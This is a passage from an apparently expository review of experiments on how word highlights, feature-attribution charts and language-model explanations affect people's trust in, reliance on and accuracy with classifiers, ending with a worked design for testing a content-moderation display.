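| Written by researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4 points on those posts but did not improve it overall. With either kind of explanation, people took about 15 seconds per post instead of 10.6.

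GPT-3.5 classified only 60% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and its mistakes were persuasive. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same thing. GPT-3.5 explained this as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of people who saw that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a moderator would still have to notice the ones that remained.

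The researchers, however, knew the correct labels when they wrote the explanations. An explanation that a post "implies that women are physically weak" comes close to stating its label. No group saw only the correct label, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning. The experiment also didn't include highlighted words, so it can't show that written explanations work better than highlighting. It does suggest that correctly stating what a post implies can help people with posts where no single word reveals the meaning.

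### Helpful explanations and correct decisions

Developers often test a display by asking people whether it helped, which is a poor substitute for checking their decisions. In the *BIASX* experiment, 78.1% of people shown the researchers' explanations and 77.1% of those shown GPT-3.5's said the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. However, only the researchers' explanations improved overall accuracy.

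Bansal and colleagues also had one of their team pick the highlights by hand for the adaptive display. On beer reviews, 70% of people with this version called the classifier's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence, but they made no better decisions. Kamei and colleagues added short written explanations to their two-colour display, and people tended to rank this version as the most useful. People scored 86.9% on the quiz with the explanations and 87.5% without them.

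People can also underrate a display that helps them. The pie chart that Qu and colleagues tested improved people's judgements, but those who had only the chart didn't rate it as noticeably more helpful, understandable or trustworthy than having no tool.

This makes it hard to interpret a recent study in which word highlights did much worse than a list of reasons. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a product review was genuine or fake. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The other listed reasons from a language model, which the researchers had told to use the kinds of clues that people look for in reviews.

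People compared highlights with written reasons on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). The average ratings were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for support in deciding. Satisfaction and understanding had a correlation of 0.99, so people were evidently repeating one overall verdict. Nobody measured whether they could tell fake reviews from genuine ones, or whether the written reasons described what the classifier had done.

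The preference for written reasons is easy to understand, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary and a reader learns very little from seeing "great" coloured. The highlighted text in the published example had also lost its punctuation and capital letters, which made it harder to read. Naveed and colleagues don't claim that written reasons are better for every task, and several participants asked for them to be combined with highlighting.

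But one of the written reasons in that example shows why liking an explanation isn't enough reason to accept a prediction. According to that reason, the review is unbelievable because the reviewer bought the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, though a parent with two children could honestly write both.

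## How explanations win trust they have not earned

A display can raise people's trust in a classifier without giving them any evidence that the classifier is reliable. Such trust is unearned, because they would have trusted a worse classifier just as much. Many designers have aimed to increase trust. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a viewpoint article, says that visualisation research on AI has had the explicit mission "to enhance trust", and argues that displays should also support scepticism.

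There are at least four routes to unearned trust, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Route | What it might look like beside a coloured text | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The display looks authoritative | A university's name, or "94% accurate" | Mostly people's own remarks |
| It contains a lot of detail | Bar charts, similar texts and statistics around the highlights | One small experiment |
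| It agrees with what the reader already believes | "Awful" highlighted in a review labelled negative | People's remarks and a strong correlation |
| Its mere presence counts as a reason | Any highlights, even on random words | Several experiments, with mixed results |

The main studies of these routes to unearned trust used tabular data, where each case is a row of named features such as age and education. The charts in these studies rank features much as a word-relevance display ranks words.

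### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used charts of a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. Both tools showed which features mattered overall, how a single feature affected the predictions, and how much each feature contributed to one person's prediction.

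Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, as if filling in missing values. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, so the chart for age had a spike there. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

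One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found the same pattern as in the SHAP chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test and the chart used the same faulty data, so their agreement couldn't reveal the fault.

Some participants trusted the tools because of their reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool had a reason for showing them. These remarks are evidence for the authority route, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would have trusted an obscure tool less. By contrast, two participants made little use of the tools, and one of them gave up on SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

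### Charts with the names swapped

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important.

People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were evidently paying some attention to the content. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the mere existence of a chart is not what matters. But people who saw the manipulated charts rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the other group did. They were also about as willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

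Their comments suggest why. One person who had seen a manipulated SHAP chart wrote that college education, full-time work, marriage and white race pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who had seen a genuine chart, said that widowed people were likely to earn more because they inherit assets. That person could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that a widowed person has lost a partner's income. A chart can always seem to agree with common sense if the reader is willing to come up with a reason after seeing it.

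The survey also asked people what the axes of the charts represented. For the chart explaining a single prediction, the answers about the score axis were:

| Description of the score axis | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
| Little more than the axis title | 23.4% |
| Wrong or no understanding | 54.6% |

People in the last group often thought the scores were the data's labels or the model's predictions. In a word-relevance display, the equivalent mistake would be to read a score of +0.5 on "good" as a 50% chance that the review is positive. All participants had access to a tutorial, so a good legend may not prevent this.

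More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw a manipulated chart and reported no "red flags".

### Settling for a good enough answer

Four years later, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) offered bounded rationality as a general explanation for this behaviour. The idea is that people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they look for an answer that is good enough instead of the best one. A chart gives them a plausible answer immediately, so they stop looking.

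To test this, they gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Four groups had an explanation tool, while the control group had a normal programming setup with hints and links but no ready-made explanations.

| What people had | Minutes spent on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59.2% |
| Static charts of an additive model | 3.9 | 44.2% |
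| Static SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's interactive Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 40.9% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 | 41.7% |

Of the five options for each question, two counted as correct, two were wrong but tempting, and one was wrong and not tempting. One question showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The right answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One tempting mistake was to focus on the large negative bar for the model's starting value. Another was to see that the person had never married and assume that this alone determined the prediction.

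Two of the five options were correct, so random guessing would get 40% right, and the groups with tools barely did better. Of their answers, 42% were correct, 43% were tempting mistakes and 15% were other mistakes, compared with 40%, 40% and 20% for guessing. If people had been drawn to plausible answers, as the theory predicts, tempting mistakes should have been much more common than under guessing. A simpler explanation, that people with charts hurried, fits the results almost as well.

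The control group had to read documentation and write or adapt code, which takes extra time however carefully people think. Kaur and colleagues suspect that this work is what helped, because it kept people engaged enough to look carefully at the results. So the experiment shows that people learned less about a model when they had ready-made charts, but not that the charts themselves misled them.

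People found the two interactive tools more demanding than the static charts and got no more answers right with them. Some used them only to confirm what they already assumed. People who were less confident in their answers and more suspicious of errors in the data tended to answer more accurately. A tool that makes people feel sure of themselves may therefore be worse, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may simply be more doubtful to begin with.

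### A model that failed every Black man

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports the most direct test of detail. "Trust junk" is an existing term for visual material that raises trust without helping anyone to judge a model. The study's model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law in the United States. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

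This model was right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive. But 94.8% of the candidates in the data had passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two rules differ only for Black men. For each Black man who really passed, the discriminatory model loses a correct answer, and for each who really failed, it gains one. With both groups written as percentages of all candidates:

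$$93.7 = 94.8 - (\text{Black men who passed}) + (\text{Black men who failed})$$

So the Black men who passed must have outnumbered those who failed by 1.1% of all candidates, or about 220 people in a dataset of 20,000. Using race and gender made the model's predictions worse, but its accuracy still looked excellent because nearly everybody passes.

The same thing can happen with text whenever one label is rare. Dhara and Sheth's toxicity classifier labeled 94% of comments correctly, but labeling every comment harmless would have been correct for 92%. The classifier looks much more impressive when a display shows only the first figure than when it shows both.

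Eighty-three people each looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. They saw one of three displays:

- The smallest named a prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the "AI system", and showed the candidate's profile and the prediction.
- The middle one added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The largest also showed how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and gave short profiles of three similar candidates.

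All of this information was correct, but none of it helped in judging whether the model was fair. The comparisons included features the model ignored, such as grades, and could easily give the impression that it had used them. The similar candidates came with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model would have failed any Black man among them.

People with the largest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Of their mistakes, 89.3% came from following the model, compared with 75.3% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the smallest display, and they were more satisfied with the explanation.

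Twelve of the 28 people with the smallest display mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions. One person wrote that the model was fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

Correll and colleagues also included the university's name and the accuracy figures to make the model seem authoritative. All three groups saw the university's name, so its effect can't be measured. Adding the accuracy figures didn't significantly raise trust, but with only 27 or 28 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The largest display added two kinds of charts together, so it is unclear which of them mattered, or whether any extra material would have had the same effect.

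The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement. Ratings of racial fairness rose from 3.9 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when people saw more than the smallest display. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly.

### When clearer charts lowered trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, found that a clear display can also reduce undeserved trust in a model. They ran eleven surveys with a total of 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Their finding is a reason to keep explanations, even though explanations can also persuade people to trust a model too much.

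Their model recommended whether to give people loans. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and only 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven recommendations with explanatory charts, including a man and a woman who were identical on every other feature but received different recommendations. In the first six surveys, each group saw a different kind of chart, such as LIME or SHAP.

People who understood the model better trusted it less, with a correlation of −0.28. The reason seems to be that they noticed the bias. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

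$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

Once the statistical model accounted for perceived bias, understanding had almost no further connection with trust (0.05 points, which could easily be chance). These are still correlations, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments. Each compared two versions that differed in one respect, and the table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
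|---|---|---|---|
| State the output and each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Keep the biased model but use a design that makes bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are encouraging, because clearer charts lowered trust in a biased model and raised trust in a fairer one. The third is worrying, because people trusted the model more when they saw the busier design, which made bias less noticeable, even though they understood the model almost equally well with either design. The busier design had extra graphs, which appeared when people pointed at a feature and accurately showed how the prediction would change with that feature's value. The other design had a simpler layout without axes.

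This third experiment helps reconcile the study with the one on trust junk. Both showed people accurate information about a discriminatory model. Trust rose when Correll and colleagues added information that did not cover the roles of race and gender, but fell when Kaufman and colleagues stated the effect of each feature, including sex. Trust partly recovered when they surrounded that information with more graphs. The amount of explanation therefore matters less than whether it makes the model's discrimination easy to see.

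Correll and colleagues provide stronger evidence about behaviour because they measured how often people followed the model's predictions, while Kaufman and colleagues measured only what people said about trust. Lower trust also doesn't always reflect better judgement. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

Feeling that one understands a model can have the opposite effect from understanding it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw explanatory charts with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised trust by 0.255, and an increase in perceived understanding accounted for 0.239 of that. Such ratings do not measure whether people actually understood more. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, perceived understanding correlated only weakly with the number of questions people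 answered correctly (0.33).

### Agreeing with the result

Kaufman and colleagues also asked people whether they thought the model would give them a loan. Those who expected to get one rated their trust in that recommendation 3.72 points higher. Those who expected a refusal but thought it would be correct rated their trust 1.54 points higher than those who disagreed. Overall, agreeing with the model's likely decision had a much larger association with trust (1.26 standard deviations) than any design change did.

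This is the best available figure for the third route, but it doesn't prove that agreement causes trust. The researchers didn't assign people to favourable or unfavourable outcomes, and someone who already trusts a model may expect a favourable outcome from it.

The agreement was also with a decision, whereas readers of a word-relevance display can agree with the highlighted reasons too. The third route could be stronger for these displays, because people have opinions about what words mean. Few people know how much working hours should affect a loan decision, but nearly everyone thinks "awful" is a good reason to call a review negative. The people who rated Schuff and colleagues' randomly coloured words seem to have read their own beliefs into the colours, though that experiment didn't measure trust.

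### From rows of features to coloured words

People probably misread score axes for text too, since SHAP scores for words come from the same kind of calculation. The problem may even be worse for text, because many displays that colour the words have no axis.

The effect of detail is less certain to carry over. A reader has to read the text anyway, so colouring its words doesn't add new material as histograms and similar candidates do. The danger is greater for displays that surround the text with extra panels, such as a map of similar texts, accuracy figures and several rival sets of scores. These panels help a developer testing a hypothesis, but they may only reassure a moderator judging one post.

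The most hopeful result, that a clear display can expose a biased model, may be the hardest to reproduce with text. In the loan data, sex was a single named feature, so its whole effect appeared in one bar. In a job application, a person's sex might affect the classifier through "she", "her", a first name, a women's college and a netball team. Attribution methods would divide the effect among all these words, and each might be highlighted too faintly to notice. Adding up their scores would show the combined effect, but someone would first have to suspect the bias and know which words to include.

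The pair of applicants who differed only in sex may also have helped make the bias visible. A display for text could similarly show two versions of a post that differ in one word, along with the prediction for each.

Kaufman and colleagues chose tabular data partly because text displays look much alike from one tool to another. Their designers still have many ways to hide or reveal a fault, though, through the choice of scale, colours and surrounding information.

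### Explanations with nothing in them

The fourth route is that an explanation can win trust even if nobody reads it. Researchers test this with placebo explanations, which look like reasons but add no information, such as "This post is toxic because it resembles toxic posts." The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, which found that people accept uninformative excuses more readily when the inconvenience to them is small.

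*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews experiments that tested whether empty explanations raise trust in computer systems, with mixed results. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that giving reasons raised people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, and that empty reasons raised it as much as real ones. In a study by Pias and colleagues, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. But Liu found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps on images had significantly different effects on people's confidence. Their heatmaps are the closest thing in these studies to a word-relevance display, and the result suggests that people do look at what a heatmap marks.

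Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming their state pension. Everyone answered ten practice questions and saw the right answer after each. One group also got useful explanations of the answers, one got empty explanations, and one got none. Everyone then answered ten more questions without help.

People given useful explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than those given empty explanations or none. Empty explanations didn't significantly improve performance compared with none, but people found them as satisfying as the useful ones. So a company that only asked its moderators whether they liked a display couldn't tell a good one from an empty one. The experiment was about learning a task, though, and people can be satisfied with an explanation without trusting it.

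Many studies can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content, because every explanation they tested had content. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations given as rules, pictures and written language for a system that searches for good settings by trial and error. All three raised people's trust in the system. With rules, the average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Since none of the three was a placebo, the increase may have been partly or entirely deserved.

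The best evidence on highlighted words is still Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment with hotel reviews. Random highlights raised agreement with the classifier, but less than real ones did. So the effect of highlights probably comes partly from their presence and partly from which words they mark.

Both the presence and the quality of an explanation can mislead people. Correll and colleagues describe a "halo effect" that Cabitza and colleagues observed in 2024, in which people assume that a model is as good or as bad as its explanation. People can then trust a poor classifier because its explanation is fluent and well chosen, or distrust a good one because its display is clumsy. Some doubts about word highlights may actually be about how the highlights are drawn.

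### Do attractive displays earn extra trust?

Correll and colleagues list aesthetic appeal among the things they didn't test, so their study doesn't show whether their largest display, which had more charts than the smallest, was also more attractive.

*Fooled by beautiful data* (Lin and Thornton, 2021) tested whether beauty affects people's trust in ordinary graphs. In three studies using graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. This could be because careful researchers also draw better-looking graphs, so a fourth study varied beauty and misleadingness separately. Beauty raised trust, but whether the graph was misleading had no effect on it.

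That is direct evidence that an attractive appearance can win unearned trust, but people were judging whether to believe a graph of data, not whether to trust a classifier's prediction after seeing it explained. A moderator who finds a heatmap attractive might believe the colours without trusting the label any more than before.

Beauty is also hard to separate from other qualities. *Vistrust* (2023) distinguishes cognitive trust in a chart, which comes from judging it, from affective trust, which comes from feelings about it. A tidier chart could increase both because it is easier to read and nicer to look at. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied a related feature, the pictures and decorations that designers add to charts. These often show familiar objects, and people tend to mistake familiarity for trustworthiness.

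An experiment could isolate the effect of a word-relevance display's beauty by changing only the typeface, spacing and palette, while keeping the words, scores and strengths of colour the same. It would have to check that people read the scores equally well in both versions, and then compare how often they accept wrong labels.

### Persuasive reasons for a news label

Written explanations can also persuade by arguing for a label. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) studied this with short extracts from political news. In August 2024, 124 people each classified three extracts as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a label and an explanation from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. Half got a one-sentence explanation and half got three points, with no highlighted words in either case.

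As a reference, the researchers used the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher. This rating may not fit a given text, since a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral paragraph. GPT-4o matched the rating only 49% of the time.

People's average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 after they saw the model's answer. The increase was almost the same whether the model's label matched the reference (0.46) or didn't (0.45). People were reading the same extract a second time, and no group saw the label alone, so some of the increase might have happened without any explanation.

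The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high after a three-point explanation (37 of 186 cases) as after a one-sentence explanation (14 of 186). Among people who at first disagreed with the model, 42% switched to its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the shorter one.

These changes of mind didn't bring people any closer to the reference labels overall:

| Change of answer | One sentence | Three points |
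|---|---|---|
| Towards the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the reference label | 5 | 14 |
| From one non-matching label to another | 4 | 9 |

People matched the reference label 47% of the time both before and after seeing the model's answer, because shifts towards the label and away from it cancelled out. When the model's label matched the reference, their rate rose from 68% to 76%, and when it didn't, their rate fell from 26% to 18%. Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern with highlights on beer reviews.

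The comparison between long and short explanations doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because the researchers generated them in separate requests and the model's label differed between requests for eight of the 60 articles. The difference in persuasiveness remained when Wang and colleagues left those articles out, but its size is uncertain because there were only 51 changes of answer in the whole study.

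One of the eight articles also shows how little a convincing reason may be worth. GPT-4o called it right-leaning when it had to explain its answer in a sentence, and centrist when it had to give three points. It gave reasons both times, and each participant saw only one of the two answers.

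## Testing a display with its users and reducing over-reliance

Before deploying a display, an organisation can test whether the highlights help its staff catch the classifier's errors or only make them agree with it more often. This test measures what Sun calls utility, which is how far an explanation helps people achieve a goal. Sun treats utility as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful display can have no utility if readers would have noticed the important words anyway.

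### Designing the trial

Suppose a forum has a classifier that labels posts as harmful or harmless, and wants to know whether to add highlights. The test participants should be the forum's own moderators, because published experiments provide little evidence about such people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Twenty used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

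The organisers take posts from the real queue and settle the correct label for each, for instance by asking several senior moderators to agree on it. They then run the classifier and note which posts it gets wrong. They should also test the scores for faithfulness first, or they won't know whether to blame a poor result on the scores or on the display. After that, they assign moderators to groups at random:

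| What the group sees | What the comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|
| The post only | (This row shows how well moderators do alone) |
| The post and the predicted label | The effect of the label |
| The same, with the classifier's confidence | The effect of the confidence figure |
| The same, with highlighted words | The effect of the highlights |

Without the groups in the middle rows, the forum could attribute an improvement to the highlights when it came from the label. A fifth group, shown randomly highlighted words, would test whether colour alone makes people agree more with the classifier, as it did in a 2018 study of hotel reviews.

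Moderators should have the same choices and time pressure as at work. If they can escalate a post, the organisers have to count escalations separately, since a moderator who escalated everything would never accept a wrong label. The software should also record how long each decision takes.

### More acceptance, less accuracy

Imagine that moderators judge 100 posts and the classifier is right about 80 of them. Nobody escalates, and with only two labels, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one. Two rates describe the moderators' mistakes:

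$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all wrong predictions}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right predictions rejected}}{\text{all right predictions}}$$

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All predictions accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
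| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |

A forum would need to measure both acceptance and accuracy. Its staff might call the highlights a success if they saw only that acceptance rose from 80% to 90%, and they might put the two-point drop in accuracy down to chance if they saw nothing else.

Such a small drop is hard to distinguish from chance. If every decision were independent, a trial would need about 5,500 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 82%. Detecting the rise in over-reliance from 40% to 70% would take about 40 decisions on wrong predictions per group, or about 200 decisions per group overall. Decisions by the same moderator tend to resemble each other, so a real trial would need more decisions for either comparison, but looking at wrong predictions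 separately would still take far fewer.

It's tempting to save moderators' time by including extra posts that the classifier gets wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and the same two rates, accuracy in the trial would fall from 75% to 62.5%, which greatly exaggerates the harm. The organisers can correct for this by weighting the rates by the classifier's usual accuracy $a$:

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-\text{under-reliance}) + (1-a)(1-\text{over-reliance})$$

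With $a = 0.8$, this gives 84% and 82% again. The correction assumes that moderators treat each prediction the same way in both settings, though people who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Whether 82 correct decisions are worse than 84 also depends on how much harm each mistake does. The highlights prevent four wrongful rejections but cause six wrongful acceptances, so they reduce the total harm only if a wrongful acceptance does less than two thirds as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The forum should compare these harms separately for each label, since accepting a wrong "harmless" label may leave a threat online.

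In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an exploratory analysis found that people were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction, with no explanation.

### Separating the model's influence from people's own mistakes

A moderator who accepts a wrong label may have made the same mistake without the classifier. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, one can't infer reliance from cases where the person and the model agreed from the start. Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before showing the prediction, and then look only at disagreements. Raees and Papangelis define two measures for this:

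- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the model's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the model was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which people keep their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

Suppose the moderators' first answers were right for 60 of the 80 posts that the classifier labelled correctly, and for 15 of the 20 that it labelled wrongly. They then disagree with it about 35 posts. Suppose too that nobody drops an answer that the classifier agrees with. This is realistic: Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, saw it in only 0.68% of cases. The totals from the first table then give:

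| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/15 = 80% | 6/15 = 40% |

Without highlights, moderators accepted eight wrong labels, but five of these matched their own first answers, so the classifier misled them only three times. With highlights, it misled them nine times.

Published figures for over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers calculate them in different ways. In their main text, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as following incorrect advice, which gives the 40% and 70% above. The formula in their appendix counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. It gives 3/35 and 9/35, or 9% and 26%, for the same behaviour. A trial report should therefore state the numerator and the denominator.

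Asking for a first answer may also change how people decide. If moderators won't have to give one at work, the main trial shouldn't ask for one either, even though this rules out the two relative measures.

### Why ratings are not enough

Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A moderator may distrust a classifier and still follow it because the queue is long, or trust it because it usually agrees with them. Neither attitude shows whether the moderator can tell its correct labels from its incorrect ones.

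Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the image:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
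| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved people's answers without making them more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy from the explanation, but someone who asked only about confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation helped people more than the prediction did.

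Ratings sometimes match performance. When Cohen and colleagues tested logic questions, the explanations people rated clearest also led to the most correct answers. But the forum can't know whether its own ratings match performance until it has measured moderators' decisions. It should still collect ratings, because moderators may switch off or ignore a display that annoys them.

### How much an ideal user could gain

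If highlights don't improve moderators' decisions, the display may be bad, or the moderators may already be doing about as well as anyone could. To tell which is true, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes comparing real people with an ideal user who knows how often each kind of text goes with each correct label and always makes the best decision this information allows.

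Their method calculates three differences:

$$\text{total room} = R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{prior}}$$

$$\text{remaining room} = R_{\text{text}} - R_{\text{people}}$$

$$\text{actual effect} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

$R_{\text{text}}$ is the ideal user's score when they see the text, and $R_{\text{prior}}$ is their score when they know only the overall frequency of each label. $R_{\text{people}}$ is their score when they see only the decisions that real people made without the explanation. $B$ is real people's score, measured with and without the explanation.

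Suppose half of the forum's 100 posts are harmful, and the best possible reader could judge 95 of them correctly. Someone who knew only that half were harmful would get 50 right, so the total room for improvement is 45. Moderators without highlights get 84 right. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the two labels, the ideal user can't improve on their decisions without seeing the posts, and the remaining room is 11. The highlights lowered the score by 2, although there was room to raise it by 11.

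Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the text and the prediction. The software computes the explanation from these, so the explanation contains no further information about the correct label. Highlights can help real people only by drawing attention to text that they would otherwise miss or misjudge.

The ideal score is hard to estimate because nearly every text is unique, so an ideal user fitted to a small collection could memorise every label and seem perfect. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar texts and check the result on texts they set aside. The estimate therefore depends on the grouping, which may ignore details a moderator would notice, such as sarcasm. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether the ideal score rises when the ideal user is given people's decisions as well as the text. If it does, people know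 something that the grouped texts leave out, and the benchmark should include it.

They applied the method to the hotel-review experiment of Lai and Tan and to the beer and book reviews of Bansal and colleagues. These are some of the actual effects on accuracy:

| Task | Explanation | Effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
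| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | Random highlights | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Highlights for one class | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Highlights for one class | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Highlights for two classes | −2 | −3 to −1 |

On hotel reviews, people without explanations achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, which left plenty to gain. On the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations gave an ideal user almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already revealed. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor results. The forum could use it in the same way, by piloting the task without highlights and dropping the plan to add them if moderators already do nearly as well as possible.

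The method doesn't show why accuracy rose, though. In the hotel-review experiment, random highlights produced most of the gain, and people did better mainly because they more often followed a classifier that was more accurate than they were. The forum therefore also needs the over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

### Reasons for and against the answer

If the trial shows that moderators accept too many wrong labels, the forum could try giving them arguments for and against each label. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this with written explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They recruited 25 high school graduates for each version of the display and gave them science and mathematics problems that most couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

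| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

When people saw reasons on both sides, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, and they accepted more of the right answers. Both changes are in the desired direction, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The seven-point drop is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. People who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements overall, though they accepted more wrong answers.

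Palod and colleagues write that one-sided reasons and full reasoning increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By this definition, false trust was highest with the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided reasons and 40.9% for reasons on both sides. One-sided reasons made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, which lowered the share. In the forum example, false trust rises only from 10% (8/80) to 16% (14/90), while over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%.

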